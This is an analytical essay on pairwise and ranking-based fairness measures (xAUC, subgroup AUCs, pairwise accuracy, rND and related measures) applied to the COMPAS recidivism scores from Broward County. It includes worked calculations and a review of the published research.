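Kallus and Zhou trained their own logistic regression on the Broward records rather than testing COMPAS itself, because they wanted finer distinctions than ten deciles allow. The model had 402 input variables, including age and prior arrests. They fitted it to 70 percent of the defendants, tested it on the other 30 percent, and repeated this for 50 random splits.

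They also counted not reoffending as the positive outcome, so a high score in their model means low risk. Their 0.604 for Black defendants is therefore the chance that a Black non-reoffender ranks as safer than a white reoffender. That is the same as the chance that the white reoffender ranks as riskier. The table restates their results in those terms, with standard errors in brackets. The second column is for RankBoost, an algorithm designed to put pairs in the right order:

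| Reoffender | Non-reoffender | Logistic regression | RankBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0.737 (0.011) | 0.745 (0.011) |
| White | White | 0.701 (0.018) | 0.703 (0.014) |
| Black | White | 0.813 (0.018) | 0.827 (0.016) |
| White | Black | 0.604 (0.023) | 0.599 (0.025) |

Kallus and Zhou sometimes swap the labels in their prose. When they discuss the normal formula, for instance, they treat reoffenders as the positive group in the COMPAS example. The paper's definitions support the reading in the table, as do the labels on the published figure, where they mark one curve as comparing Black "innocents" with white "recidivators".

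Kallus and Zhou's result is almost certainly about reoffending in general, although they describe the outcome as violent recidivism. They used a file of 6,167 people prepared by Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*. According to Friedler and colleagues, that file records whether a person was rearrested within two years for any offence, and their separate file for violent offences has 4,010 people.

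The logistic regression looks slightly better for Black defendants by within-group AUC, although the difference of 0.036 is less than twice its standard error. The cross-group results differ much more, by 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.03 if the two estimates are independent. RankBoost has a cross-group gap of 0.23, so the result does not depend on the choice of a simple model.

The model separates white reoffenders from Black non-reoffenders much less well than it separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders of the same race. The AUC for the cross-race comparison is 0.604. Kallus and Zhou call these two groups "nearly indistinguishable," which is a little strong for that value, since an AUC of 0.5 would mean the score ranked them no better than chance.

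The result weakens Northpointe's accuracy equity argument because it shows that AUCs can be similar within each race even when there is a wide gap between races. It does not establish the size of the gap for COMPAS, which uses a different formula and different inputs.

### The gap for COMPAS labels

ProPublica's and Downey's counts are enough to calculate the gap for the actual COMPAS labels. The figures in this part come from those counts, not from Kallus and Zhou's paper.

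Treat the low-risk and higher-risk labels as a score with two values. A reoffender from group a outranks a non-reoffender from group b if the reoffender has the higher-risk label and the non-reoffender does not. The probability of this is

TPR(a) × [1 − FPR(b)]

The two people are tied if both have the higher-risk label or both have the low-risk label, which has probability

TPR(a) × FPR(b) + [1 − TPR(a)] × [1 − FPR(b)]

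Adding half of the second expression to the first cancels the products and leaves

xAUC(a, b) = 1/2 + [TPR(a) − FPR(b)] / 2

The same formula gives the within-group AUC when both rates come from one group. The results are:

| Reoffender | Non-reoffender | Share of pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 36% | 0.636 |
| White | White | 15% | 0.644 |
| Black | White | 30% | 0.743 |
| White | Black | 18% | 0.537 |

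| Reoffender | Non-reoffender | Share of pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | 66% | 0.652 |
| Woman | Woman | 3% | 0.644 |
| Man | Woman | 19% | 0.654 |
| Woman | Man | 12% | 0.642 |

The gap by race is 0.743 − 0.537 = 0.206, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.18 to 0.23. The gap by sex is 0.654 − 0.642 = 0.012, with a 95 percent interval of about −0.02 to 0.04, so there may be no gap by sex.

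The racial gap is close to Kallus and Zhou's 0.21, but the agreement is partly luck, because their model outputs probabilities with few ties, whereas nearly half of the pairs here are tied. Splitting the higher-risk label into medium and high breaks some of the ties. Flores and colleagues reported error rates for a cut-off of 8 in a slightly smaller sample. With those rates, the cross-group AUCs become about 0.77 and 0.55, a gap of about 0.22. Using all ten decile scores would break more ties and could change the gap again.

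The two-label formula also shows how these measures are related to the error rates. Subtracting xAUC(b, a) from xAUC(a, b) gives

xAUC gap = [(TPR(a) − TPR(b)) + (FPR(a) − FPR(b))] / 2

The xAUC gap is the average of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. The corresponding result for the within-group AUCs has a minus sign:

AUC(a) − AUC(b) = [(TPR(a) − TPR(b)) − (FPR(a) − FPR(b))] / 2

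The true positive rate is 0.197 higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and the false positive rate is 0.214 higher. The within-group comparison takes half the difference between these two gaps, so they almost cancel, leaving −0.008. The cross-group comparison takes their average, which is 0.206. This is why Northpointe could report equal AUCs from the same records in which ProPublica found very unequal error rates.

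Differences between groups can also cancel out in the xAUC gap. If a tool had a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate for white defendants, it would be more accurate for them, but the xAUC gap could be zero. The within-group AUCs would then show the difference. An auditor needs both measures to detect both kinds of imbalance.

### Why a calibrated score can have a gap

Kallus and Zhou report that their model was well calibrated overall and within each race. It still had a large gap, which a difference in base rates is enough to explain.

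Consider again a label with two values, and suppose that it has the same predictive values in two groups. Let v be the share of people with the higher-risk label who reoffend, and u the smaller share of people with the low-risk label who do. If a fraction q of a group gets the higher-risk label, the group's base rate is

p = qv + (1 − q)u

Since v is greater than u, the group with the higher base rate must have the larger q. Its error rates follow from the same quantities:

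TPR = qv / [qv + (1 − q)u]

FPR = q(1 − v) / [q(1 − v) + (1 − q)(1 − u)]

Unless one of the labels is always right, the true positive rate and the false positive rate both increase with q, so both are higher in the group with the higher base rate. The xAUC gap is the average of the groups' differences in these two rates, so it cannot be zero.

In the Broward file as a whole, 61 percent of people with the higher-risk label reoffended, as did 31 percent of those with the low-risk label. For a label to have the same two rates within each sex, it would have to flag 15 percent of women and 53 percent of men as higher-risk. The cross-group AUCs would then be 0.80 for male reoffenders paired with female non-reoffenders and 0.43 for female reoffenders paired with male non-reoffenders, a gap of 0.37. Because the second value is below 0.5, when a woman who reoffended is paired with a man who did not,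 he would outrank her more often than she would outrank him.

With the actual COMPAS labels, the gap between the sexes is only 0.012 because COMPAS gives women higher scores than equally risky men. Correcting that error would make the gap wider than the current one between Black and white defendants.

A gap can arise even when the scores are the exact risks. The hypothetical judge in the earlier example of infra-marginality knew everyone's true risk. In group A, 50 people had a 20 percent risk and 50 had a 60 percent risk. In group B, 80 people had a 20 percent risk and 20 had a 60 percent risk. If the judge ranks people by risk, a reoffender from A outranks a non-reoffender from B with probability 0.82, counting ties as half. A reoffender from B outranks a non-reoffender from A with probability 0.55. The gap of 0.27 arises because A has more people at the higher risk level.

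Equal base rates do not guarantee a gap of zero either. Everyone in group C had a 40 percent risk, which gives C the same base rate as A. The two cross-group AUCs still differ, at 0.75 and 0.67, because A's risks are spread out and C's are not. Similarly, Kallus and Zhou's formula for normally distributed scores can give a gap when groups have equal average scores but different variances.

### Whose chance of misranking should be equal

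Kallus and Zhou caution that when base rates differ, treating the gap in their measure as unfair assumes "equipoise". By this they mean a wish for a random Black non-reoffender and a random white non-reoffender to face similar chances of misranking, even though the population does not contain reoffenders and non-reoffenders of each race in equal proportions.

The Broward counts show how much depends on this assumption. If ties count as half, the COMPAS labels misrank 46 percent of the pairs made up of a Black non-reoffender and a white reoffender. They misrank 26 percent of the pairs made up of a white non-reoffender and a Black reoffender. But there are far more pairs of the second kind:

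| Non-reoffender | Reoffender | Pairs | Share misranked | Number misranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 1.73 million | 46% | 0.80 million |
| White | Black | 2.83 million | 26% | 0.73 million |

The shares are very different, but the totals are close. The file contains almost twice as many Black reoffenders as white reoffenders, partly because it contains more Black defendants and partly because a larger proportion of them faced a new charge. The shares matter to someone who thinks every non-reoffender deserves the same chance of ranking below a reoffender of the other race. They are also the better basis for a claim about fairness to individuals, since the totals would change if the county assessed more white defendants. But the totals describe how often each kind of misranking would occur in a list of these people.

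### The reviewers' doubts

In the reviews released by NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2019, reviewers disagreed about what the measure was for. One wrote that even the best possible predictor could have a large xAUC gap, while a score that consistently overestimated one group's risk might have none. The reviewer added that "misranking" suggests a fault that someone should fix, but Kallus and Zhou advise caution about adjusting scores to close the gap.

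Both parts of this objection are correct. The judge who knows everyone's exact risk has an xAUC gap of 0.27, and COMPAS has almost no gap by sex even though it overstates women's risk relative to men's. So the presence or absence of an xAUC gap is not evidence of whether a score is right about anyone's risk.

The authors replied that no measures had existed specifically for the disparate impact of continuous risk scores. The reviewer answered that psychologists had long had one, the regression test that Flores and colleagues applied to COMPAS. Flores and colleagues found no bias by race with that test, whereas xAUC suggested some, and the reviewer asked which result to believe.

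The two methods disagree about sex as well as race. In the 2016 version of her paper, Chouldechova wrote that early applications of the psychologists' standards to COMPAS and another risk tool suggested predictive bias by gender but not by race. The xAUC gap, by contrast, is large by race and close to zero by sex.

The two results are compatible. The regression test checks whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, which was Northpointe's concern. The xAUC gap, like ProPublica's error rates, depends on how scores are distributed among people with known outcomes. A second reviewer made this connection in defending the paper, describing xAUC as a way to extend an established idea of fairness to rankings. That reviewer thought it unreasonable to expect a machine learning paper to settle when a society should give up accuracy for a smaller gap.

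The NeurIPS summary of the discussion called the trouble with differing base rates a potential weakness but not a fatal one, and noted that the authors had not claimed xAUC was superior to other measures.

Later work shows why the reviewers' doubts matter. In *FairPOT*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a new model on the 7,214 Broward records and used the xAUC gap to compare women and men. They call a group disadvantaged if its reoffenders are less likely to outrank the other group's non-reoffenders, and they treat women as disadvantaged by that definition. Their method moves some or all of the women's scores towards the distribution of men's scores, starting with the highest-scoring women.

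That definition suits their medical example, a score for autism, because a girl with the condition who ranks low could miss out on attention she needs. It fits criminal justice poorly, because when a woman who reoffends ranks below a man who doesn't, the error works in her favor. Liu and colleagues note that women tend to get lower scores in recidivism prediction. If those lower scores reflect women's lower rate of reoffending, raising them would close the gap by overstating women's risk, which COMPAS already does.

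## Other pair comparisons, and what a single average hides

Kallus and Zhou compare groups through pairs of people. Two other teams published similar measures in 2019, one for filtering online comments and one for recommending content. The measures differ in which pairs of people, comments or items they compare, and each kind of pair reveals a different mistake.

### A subgroup and its background

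*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) studies software that scores comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness that might drive someone out of a discussion. Such software can give a harmless comment a high score because it mentions a group that people often insult. A high score counts against the commenter, as a high COMPAS score counts against the defendant.

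The five measures in the table divide the data into a subgroup and a "background", which is everyone else. The table applies them to the COMPAS labels, using the counts from ProPublica and Downey and treating each tie as half. White defendants are the background for Black defendants, and men are the background for women.

| Measure | Pair drawn | Black defendants | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup reoffender and subgroup non-reoffender | 0.636 | 0.644 |
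| BPSN AUC | Background reoffender and subgroup non-reoffender | 0.537 | 0.654 |
| BNSP AUC | Subgroup reoffender and background non-reoffender | 0.743 | 0.642 |
| Positive average equality gap | Two reoffenders, one from each group | +0.099 | −0.010 |
| Negative average equality gap | Two non-reoffenders, one from each group | +0.107 | −0.002 |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", and BNSP stands for "background negative, subgroup positive". When there are only two groups, the BPSN and BNSP AUCs are the same as the two cross-group AUCs.

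The average equality gap compares people who had the same outcome:

average equality gap = 1/2 − (probability that the background member has the higher score)

A gap of zero means that neither group tends to outrank the other, and a positive gap means that the subgroup's scores tend to be higher. For a binary prediction, the gap is half the difference between the groups' true positive rates (for reoffenders) or false positive rates (for non-reoffenders).

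Because a high COMPAS score is a disadvantage, a low BPSN AUC signals harm to the subgroup. It means that Black people who did not reoffend often rank above white people who did, so they would be false positives at many cut-offs. A low BNSP AUC would mean that Black reoffenders rank below white non-reoffenders, which favours the former and harms the latter. A low subgroup AUC reflects both kinds of error within the group, since officials would learn little from the score about which members will reoffend.

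The negative average equality gap comes closest to ProPublica's complaint because it measures which group scores higher among people who stayed free of new charges. It can also show a shift that does not appear in the AUCs. Borkan and colleagues simulated a score that ran slightly high for one subgroup but still placed every positive case above every negative one. All three AUCs were perfect, and only the average equality gaps showed the shift. If a county set supervision by such a score, people in that subgroup who stayed free of new charges would still be supervised more closely than others who did.

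Like the xAUC gap, this measure can differ from zero even when every score is right. For the hypothetical judge who knew everyone's exact risk, the negative average equality gap between groups A and B would be 0.11, about the same as the COMPAS gap by race.

### Pairwise accuracy

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, worked on a recommender system at Google. Their basic measure, pairwise accuracy, is the chance that an item the user clicked ranks above a relevant item the user did not click. They split it into accuracy within a group and accuracy between groups, and give an example with three items from group A and three from group B:

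| Ranking, highest first | Clicked item | Correct pairs within the group | Correct pairs between groups | All correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 | A1 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 | B1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Overall accuracy is the same in both rows, but in the second row every item from B ranks below every item from A, even though the user wanted one from B. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two parts, so it can hide this difference.

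*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) points out that the within-group version is the same requirement as equal within-group AUCs. It is therefore Northpointe's "accuracy equity" in another setting. The between-group version is the xAUC comparison, but it also requires that users engaged equally with the clicked items afterwards. Beutel and colleagues added that condition to avoid rewarding clickbait. A rough equivalent for COMPAS would be to compare only reoffenders whose new charges were equally serious.

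Carrying the measure over to criminal justice takes some care, because a high rank is a benefit for a recommended item. Beutel and colleagues assign each pair to the group of the clicked item, since the harm they worry about is a deserving item ranked too low. With COMPAS, the corresponding worry is a non-reoffender ranked too high, so an auditor should assign each pair to the group of the non-reoffender. The choice changes which group has the better figure:

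| Person whose race defines the group | Compared with | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reoffender | Reoffenders of both races | 0.603 | 0.710 |
| Reoffender | Non-reoffenders of both races | 0.684 | 0.586 |

COMPAS labels rank Black reoffenders correctly more often than white reoffenders, but they rank Black non-reoffenders correctly less often than white non-reoffenders. Someone who looked only at the result for reoffenders might conclude that the labels serve Black defendants better.

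Kallus and Zhou calculated the same two comparisons for their own model and called them balanced xAUCs. The gap was 0.083 for non-reoffenders and 0.125 for reoffenders. They inferred that the racial disparity came more from undue leniency towards white reoffenders than from harshness towards Black non-reoffenders. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference between the two gaps is only about 1.4 times its standard error if the estimates are independent. For the COMPAS labels, the two gaps are almost equal.

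### Five comparisons behind all the others

In *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020) showed that these requirements all come from five elementary conditions. Two groups and two outcomes give four distributions of scores, which can be paired in six ways. Two of these pairs compare people from different groups who had the same outcome. Each person should outrank the other half the time, which gives two conditions. The other four pairs compare a reoffender with a non-reoffender, and their AUCs should all be equal, which gives three more.

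Each quantity in the table is zero if the condition holds. In the comparison by sex, women replace Black defendants and men replace white defendants.

| Elementary quantity | By race | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a Black non-reoffender outranks a white one, minus 1/2 | 0.107 | −0.002 |
| 1/2, minus the chance that a Black reoffender outranks a white one | −0.099 | 0.010 |
| With white non-reoffenders: AUC for white reoffenders minus AUC for Black reoffenders | −0.099 | 0.010 |
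| The xAUC gap | 0.206 | −0.012 |
| With Black non-reoffenders: AUC for white reoffenders minus AUC for Black reoffenders | −0.099 | 0.010 |

The three figures of −0.099 match only because the labels have two values. With all ten deciles they could differ.

The theorem covers any requirement that sets one AUC equal to another, including AUCs that pool the groups. If every score would meet the requirement when the two groups had identical distributions, then the requirement is equivalent to setting some weighted sum of the five quantities to zero. The theorem also rules out requirements that would be unfair in themselves, such as requiring that Black reoffenders and Black non-reoffenders be equally likely to outrank a white non-reoffender. If the groups had identical distributions, only a score that ranked people no better than chance could meet it.

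Equal within-group AUCs correspond to giving the last three quantities equal weight. For COMPAS by race, their sum is

−0.099 + 0.206 − 0.099 = 0.008

which is the difference between the within-group AUCs of 0.644 and 0.636. Northpointe's near-zero result is therefore a sum of three large gaps that cancel. By sex, each of the five is close to zero, so the agreement there does not depend on cancellation.

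### Equal areas and the threshold in use

Vogel and colleagues object to all of these measures. If two continuous ROC curves have equal areas beneath them, neither can lie above the other everywhere, so they must cross. Equal areas guarantee nothing more, and the crossing may be far from the threshold an agency uses.

In their example, a bank approves loans above a certain score, so here a high score is good. The score meets an AUC requirement because creditworthy applicants from both groups are equally likely to outrank someone who would default. Creditworthy people in one group mostly score close to 1, with a few much lower, while those in the other are spread fairly evenly from about 0.6 to 1. At a threshold of 0.85, the bank wrongly rejects 30 percent of creditworthy people in the first group and 60 percent in the second. The rates are equal only at 0.72, where both are 20 percent, but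 there the bank would also approve about a quarter of those who would default.

Borkan and colleagues had already proved a version of the crossing result for their average equality gap. They also simulated a subgroup whose scores had the same average as the background's but a wider spread, and none of their five measures detected the difference.

With coarse scores like COMPAS deciles, the average equality gap can be zero even when no cut-off that flags some people but not all gives the two groups equal false positive rates. Suppose that every man who did not reoffend scores 5, while half the women who did not reoffend score 2 and half score 8. A random woman from this set outranks a random man half the time, so the average equality gap is zero. But any cut-off from 3 to 5 gives a false positive rate of 100 percent for men and 50 percent for women, and any cut-off from 6 to 8 gives 0 percent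 for men and 50 percent for women.

Equal within-group AUCs guarantee even less, because the point where the groups' ROC curves cross may correspond to a different cut-off in each group, as happens with COMPAS by race. Ten deciles allow only nine useful cut-offs, so an auditor can list the error rates at each one.

### Training a new score on the COMPAS data

Vogel and colleagues tested their argument on about 9,400 COMPAS records. They trained a small neural network to predict recidivism, keeping a fifth of the records for testing, and compared Black defendants with everyone else. They did not use the COMPAS decile scores, so their results describe the network's scores.

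Ordinary training looks for the score with the highest AUC. To add a fairness requirement, they subtracted a penalty:

objective = AUC − λ × |gap between the groups|

A larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap. Because the score can hurt people, they required that non-reoffenders in both groups have the same chance of ranking above a random reoffender.

They also tried penalties at chosen points on the curve. First they found the cut-off that flags one in eight non-reoffenders who are not Black, and penalized any difference from the share of Black non-reoffenders whom it flags. They did the same at one in four, and again for reoffenders. The results on the test records were:

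| | No requirement | Equal AUCs | Chosen points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gap between the two AUCs | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Non-reoffenders, gap at one in eight | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Non-reoffenders, gap at one in four | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Reoffenders, gap at one in eight | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Reoffenders, gap at one in four | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Without a fairness requirement, the score made many more ranking errors for Black non-reoffenders than for other non-reoffenders. A cut-off that flagged a quarter of the others would have flagged 57 percent of the Black non-reoffenders. Requiring equal AUCs removed the average gap, but the score still made slightly more errors for Black non-reoffenders in the top quarter of scores, where a court might set its threshold for denying bail. The penalties at chosen points nearly eliminated that difference.

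These results support the objection less strongly than the credit example does. The AUC requirement alone already cut the gap at one in eight from 0.26 to 0.06. Using the chosen points then brought back an average gap of 0.05, which must come from lower in the ranking. An agency that is sure of its threshold should prefer the chosen points to the AUC requirement alone, but for one that uses the whole scale, neither option is clearly better.

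Their test on census records, where the network predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, is a clearer case. Before correction, low-earning men often ranked above high-earning women. Training for equal xAUCs reduced the gap between them from 0.16 to 0.02, partly because opposite errors offset each other. High-earning women now scored higher than high-earning men, while low-earning men still scored higher than low-earning women. At one of the chosen points, the gap among high earners grew from 0.06 to 0.14.

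Matching the groups at every possible threshold would avoid such surprises, but Vogel and colleagues say that it often ruins the ranking. They prove instead that a few well-placed points can control a whole range. If the gap at each point is at most ε, then

largest gap anywhere ≤ ε + [(B + b) / (2b)] × (widest spacing between points)

Here b and B are the smallest and largest slopes of the cumulative score distributions. The proof requires smooth distributions, so it does not apply to decile scores, whose cumulative distributions rise in steps.

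AUC drops only from 0.72 to 0.70, which means the score misranks two more pairs in every hundred. With around 1,900 test records, the sampling error of each AUC is about 0.01. But AUC is a poor measure of what a court would lose, because the number of additional crimes depends on which defendants fall on each side of a single threshold. Equal error rates would also make the predictive values for Black and white defendants diverge, as follows from Chouldechova's identity.

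### Adjusting scores after the fact

An agency that buys its risk tool cannot retrain it, but it could change the scores afterwards. Kallus and Zhou tried this with their own model, in which a high score x is the predicted chance of not reoffending. They left white defendants' scores alone and replaced each Black defendant's score with

h(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αx − 2)))

They then searched for the α that best closed the xAUC gap and found 4.70. Because h always rises with x, Black defendants' within-group AUC does not change.

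| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black non-reoffender ranks as safer than white reoffender | 0.604 | 0.724 |
| White non-reoffender ranks as safer than Black reoffender | 0.813 | 0.716 |
| Overall AUC | 0.743 | 0.730 |

The first kind of pair gains more than the second loses, but the overall AUC still falls, partly because the data contain far more pairs of the second kind.

Kallus and Zhou also considered adjusting one group's scores until true positive rates match at every threshold. Reoffenders in both groups then have the same distribution of scores, so the AUC for group b's reoffenders against group a's non-reoffenders equals AUC(a). Likewise, the AUC for group a's reoffenders against group b's non-reoffenders equals AUC(b). The remaining xAUC gap is the difference between the two within-group AUCs. With Northpointe's figures of 0.692 and 0.693, almost no gap would remain, provided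 the scores were fine enough to match exactly. Although Northpointe did not mention it, "accuracy equity" therefore implies that moving one group's scores up or down the scale could close the xAUC gap almost entirely without reordering anyone within a group.

Kallus and Zhou present the exercise as a demonstration of how much distortion equal xAUCs would take, and the formula shows why they advise caution. Suppose a court detains anyone whose adjusted risk reaches a common cut-off. For Black defendants, that cut-off corresponds to a higher original prediction:

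| Common cut-off | Original risk at which a white defendant reaches it | Original risk at which a Black defendant reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 57% |
| 70% | 70% | 75% |

A single cut-off on adjusted scores is thus the same policy as separate cut-offs on the original ones. A white defendant with a predicted risk of 52 percent would go to jail, while a Black defendant at 55 percent would go home. Since the original model was well calibrated within each race, the adjusted scores would understate Black defendants' recorded risk over most of the scale. Officials who didn't know this would misjudge defendants.

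Training under a requirement can avoid an explicit split of this kind. The developer needs each person's race during training, but the finished formula can leave it out, so two defendants with identical answers get identical scores. A less visible drawback is that the formula presumably gives less weight to answers that predict reoffending but differ by race, which makes the score less accurate for some people in both groups.

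### Moving only the top scores

FairPOT, which Liu and colleagues tested on women and men in the Broward records, limits how many people's scores it changes. It matches women's scores to the men's distribution, roughly by rank, so that a woman at the 90th percentile for women would get the score of a man at the 90th percentile for men. A setting called λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the share of women who receive the new score, starting with the highest scorers.

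The unadjusted model had an AUC of 0.704. Over 20 random splits of the data, FairPOT's average AUC was higher than that of three rival methods at every size of xAUC gap. The rivals included Kallus and Zhou's transformation and Cui and colleagues' reordering method.

Liu and colleagues also address the problem of thresholds by measuring AUC only among the highest-scoring people. In the top 30 percent of the COMPAS records, a reoffender outranked a non-reoffender 62 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent in the whole file. Some drop is normal because people near the top are more alike. Retraining the model to focus on that group raised the figure to 64 percent, and adjusting the retrained scores could then both increase accuracy and narrow the gap compared with the original model.

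A partial adjustment can give two women with almost the same original score quite different final scores if one falls just inside the top share and the other just outside it.

The direction of the adjustment matters even more. When Liu and colleagues moved men's scores towards women's instead, the trade-off between AUC and the xAUC gap hardly changed. But if men have the higher scores, raising women's scores would expose more women to detention, while lowering men's scores would spare some men. AUC and xAUC depend only on the order of the scores, so an agency can't use them to choose between the two adjustments.

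### When the group label is wrong

All of these methods rely on knowing which group each person belongs to. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, examined what happens when some group labels are wrong. They require that no AUC for a pair of groups exceed the overall AUC. Because the overall AUC is a weighted average of the group-pair AUCs, they must all be equal to meet this requirement.

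They prove that if a score meets the requirement with faulty labels, then with the true labels each AUC exceeds the overall AUC by at most a bound γ. If the errors leave the proportions of the groups unchanged, γ need not exceed the share of pairs in which at least one person's label is wrong. For example, if 5 percent of race labels were wrong at random in each group, about 10 percent of pairs would contain an error, so an excess of up to 0.10 could go unnoticed. This worst-case excess is half the size of the racial xAUC gap for COMPAS labels.

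Their remedy is to train the score to meet the requirement for every set of pairs that differs from the recorded one by no more than γ. They tested it on census, bank marketing and credit default records, and on images for detecting deepfakes, but not on COMPAS. In the census data, with half of the sex labels flipped, the largest difference between a group AUC and the overall AUC was 0.032 with their method, 0.037 with a method they credit to Vogel and colleagues, and 0.077 with no fairness requirement.

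The advantage over the older method is small. Both fairness methods did about as well with half of all sex labels flipped at random as with a tenth flipped, even though flipping half removes all information about sex from the labels. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from something other than knowing who belongs to which group.

The risk to an individual is greater when a method adjusts finished scores, because the person's recorded group determines which formula applies. Under Kallus and Zhou's transformation, a Black defendant with a predicted risk of 55 percent would have an adjusted risk of 47 percent. If a clerk had recorded the same defendant as white, the figure would stay at 55 percent, above a 50 percent cut-off instead of below it.

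## Where each group falls in a list sorted by score

Unlike the xAUC gap and related measures, rank-position measures don't use data on who reoffended. An analyst sorts everyone by score and checks whether a group's members are spread evenly down the list or bunched towards one end. The standard is statistical parity, which holds when a person's position doesn't depend on their group.

Checking where each group falls in a ranking suits hiring and admissions. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2021), a survey of the field, describes a university that interviews applicants in ranked order. Half the applicants are women, but only one of the top four is. The university could require two women in the top four. Because interviews start at the top, it could also require women to make up about half the list at every point down to fourth place.

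### Three measures of spread

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, proposed three ways to put a number on this. The simplest is the normalized discounted difference, or rND:

rND = (1 / Z) × sum over i = 10, 20, 30, … of |share of the first i people − share of the whole list| / log₂ i

The analyst cuts the list after every tenth person and finds how far the studied group's share above the cut is from its share of the whole list. Dividing each difference by log₂ i gives less weight to cuts further down. Z is the largest possible sum of these weighted differences for a list of that length and a group of that size, so dividing by Z makes rND range from 0 (an even spread) to 1 (complete separation).

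One of the paper's example lists has five men and five women, in the order M M F M M F M F F F. With only ten people, the cuts have to be closer together, here after every second person:

| Cut after | Women so far | Women's share | Gap from 50% | Gap / log₂ i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 2 | 33% | 0.167 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 3 | 38% | 0.125 | 0.042 |
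| 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.731. A list with all five men first would give 0.921, the largest possible total, so rND is 0.731 / 0.921 = 0.79. If men and women alternated, rND would be 0.

The second measure, rKL, replaces the gap at each cut with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. If w is the group's share above the cut and W its share overall, the divergence is

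w × log(w / W) + (1 − w) × log[(1 − w) / (1 − W)]

For the list above, rKL is 0.69. Unlike rND, it works for more than two groups, and it is smoother, which makes it easier to use in training a model.

The third measure, rRD, takes the ratio of group members to other people above each cut and finds how far it is from the same ratio for the whole list. This works badly for a majority group. If a group makes up 80 percent of the list, its overall ratio is 4. A 90 percent share above a cut gives a ratio of 9, a difference of 5, while a 70 percent share gives a ratio of 2.3, a difference of 1.7. Both shares are 10 percentage points from 80 percent, but the higher one counts three times as much.

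Yang and Stoyanovich also set the ratio to zero when its numerator or denominator is zero, so a top ten made up entirely of women gets the same ratio as a top ten with no women. They conclude that rRD is meaningful only for a group that makes up at most half of the list and is not favoured in it.

### The values for COMPAS

Yang and Stoyanovich applied the measures to ProPublica's file of about 7,000 defendants, of whom 51 percent were Black and 19 percent were women. They ranked people by each of the two COMPAS scores and by number of prior arrests:

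| Ranked by | rND, race | rKL, race | rND, sex | rRD, sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism score | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Violent recidivism score | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Prior arrests | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The sentence that gives the two race values of 0.44 names only the recidivism score, but the second value must be for the violence score. By sex, rKL was between 0.01 and 0.02 for all three rankings. There is no rRD by race because Black defendants are a majority of the dataset.

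Yang and Stoyanovich found it interesting that prior arrests looked much less fair by rND than by rKL. Most of this difference follows from the formulas, which mostly measure the same thing on different scales. For small gaps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows with the square of the gap, so rKL comes out near the square of rND. The square of 0.44 is 0.19, and the square of 0.23 is 0.05.

The exact rND values are less informative for two reasons. First, COMPAS deciles take only ten values, so on average more than 700 people share each score. Their order within that block is arbitrary, and the paper does not explain how ties were broken. Second, rND gives later cuts only slightly less weight than earlier ones. In a list of 7,214 people, the ten cuts within the first hundred positions carry only about 3 percent of the total weight, so rND reflects the rest of the list more than its top.

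Even so, the difference between the race and sex results is too large to be explained by the method alone. A random ordering of the same people would give an rND of about 0.02.

### What a low value by sex means

An rND of 0.15 is not necessarily good news for women. The measure uses absolute gaps, so it does not show which end of the list women are nearer to, and it does not account for how often they reoffend. Women's base rate is lower, so a list that reflected recorded risk would have noticeably more of them towards the low-risk end.

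In Downey's counts, women are 19 percent of the file and 18 percent of the people labeled higher-risk. With the label recalculated earlier to have the same predictive values for both sexes, they would be only 6 percent of that group. The even spread therefore results from the calibration problem, and fixing it would raise rND by sex.

The same calculation raises rND for race. Black defendants make up 66 percent of the higher-risk group and 51 percent of the file. They would make up 75 percent of the higher-risk group if the label had the same predictive values for Black defendants, white defendants and everyone else. In both comparisons, a label that tracked the recorded outcomes more closely would score worse on rND.

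The gap in base rates is about the same size by race as by sex, so base rates alone do not explain why rND is three times as high by race.

### Guaranteeing a minimum share

Other researchers have used the same idea to change rankings. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that guarantees a protected group a minimum share of the top of a list. It begins with a statistical test. Suppose a weighted coin toss gave each place to a member of the group with probability p. The ranking fails if, at any point, it contains so few members that such tosses would rarely produce so few.

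If p is 50 percent and "rarely" means at most 10 percent of the time, a list can open with three men, because three tosses in a row go against women 12.5 percent of the time. It cannot open with four, which would happen only 6.3 percent of the time. The test therefore requires at least one woman in the first four places, two in the first seven and three in the first nine. The ten-person list above passes, despite its rND of 0.79, because a short list offers little evidence of unfairness. For long lists, the method lowers the 10 percent threshold at each position, because it would otherwise reject many fair rankings when checking hundreds of positions.

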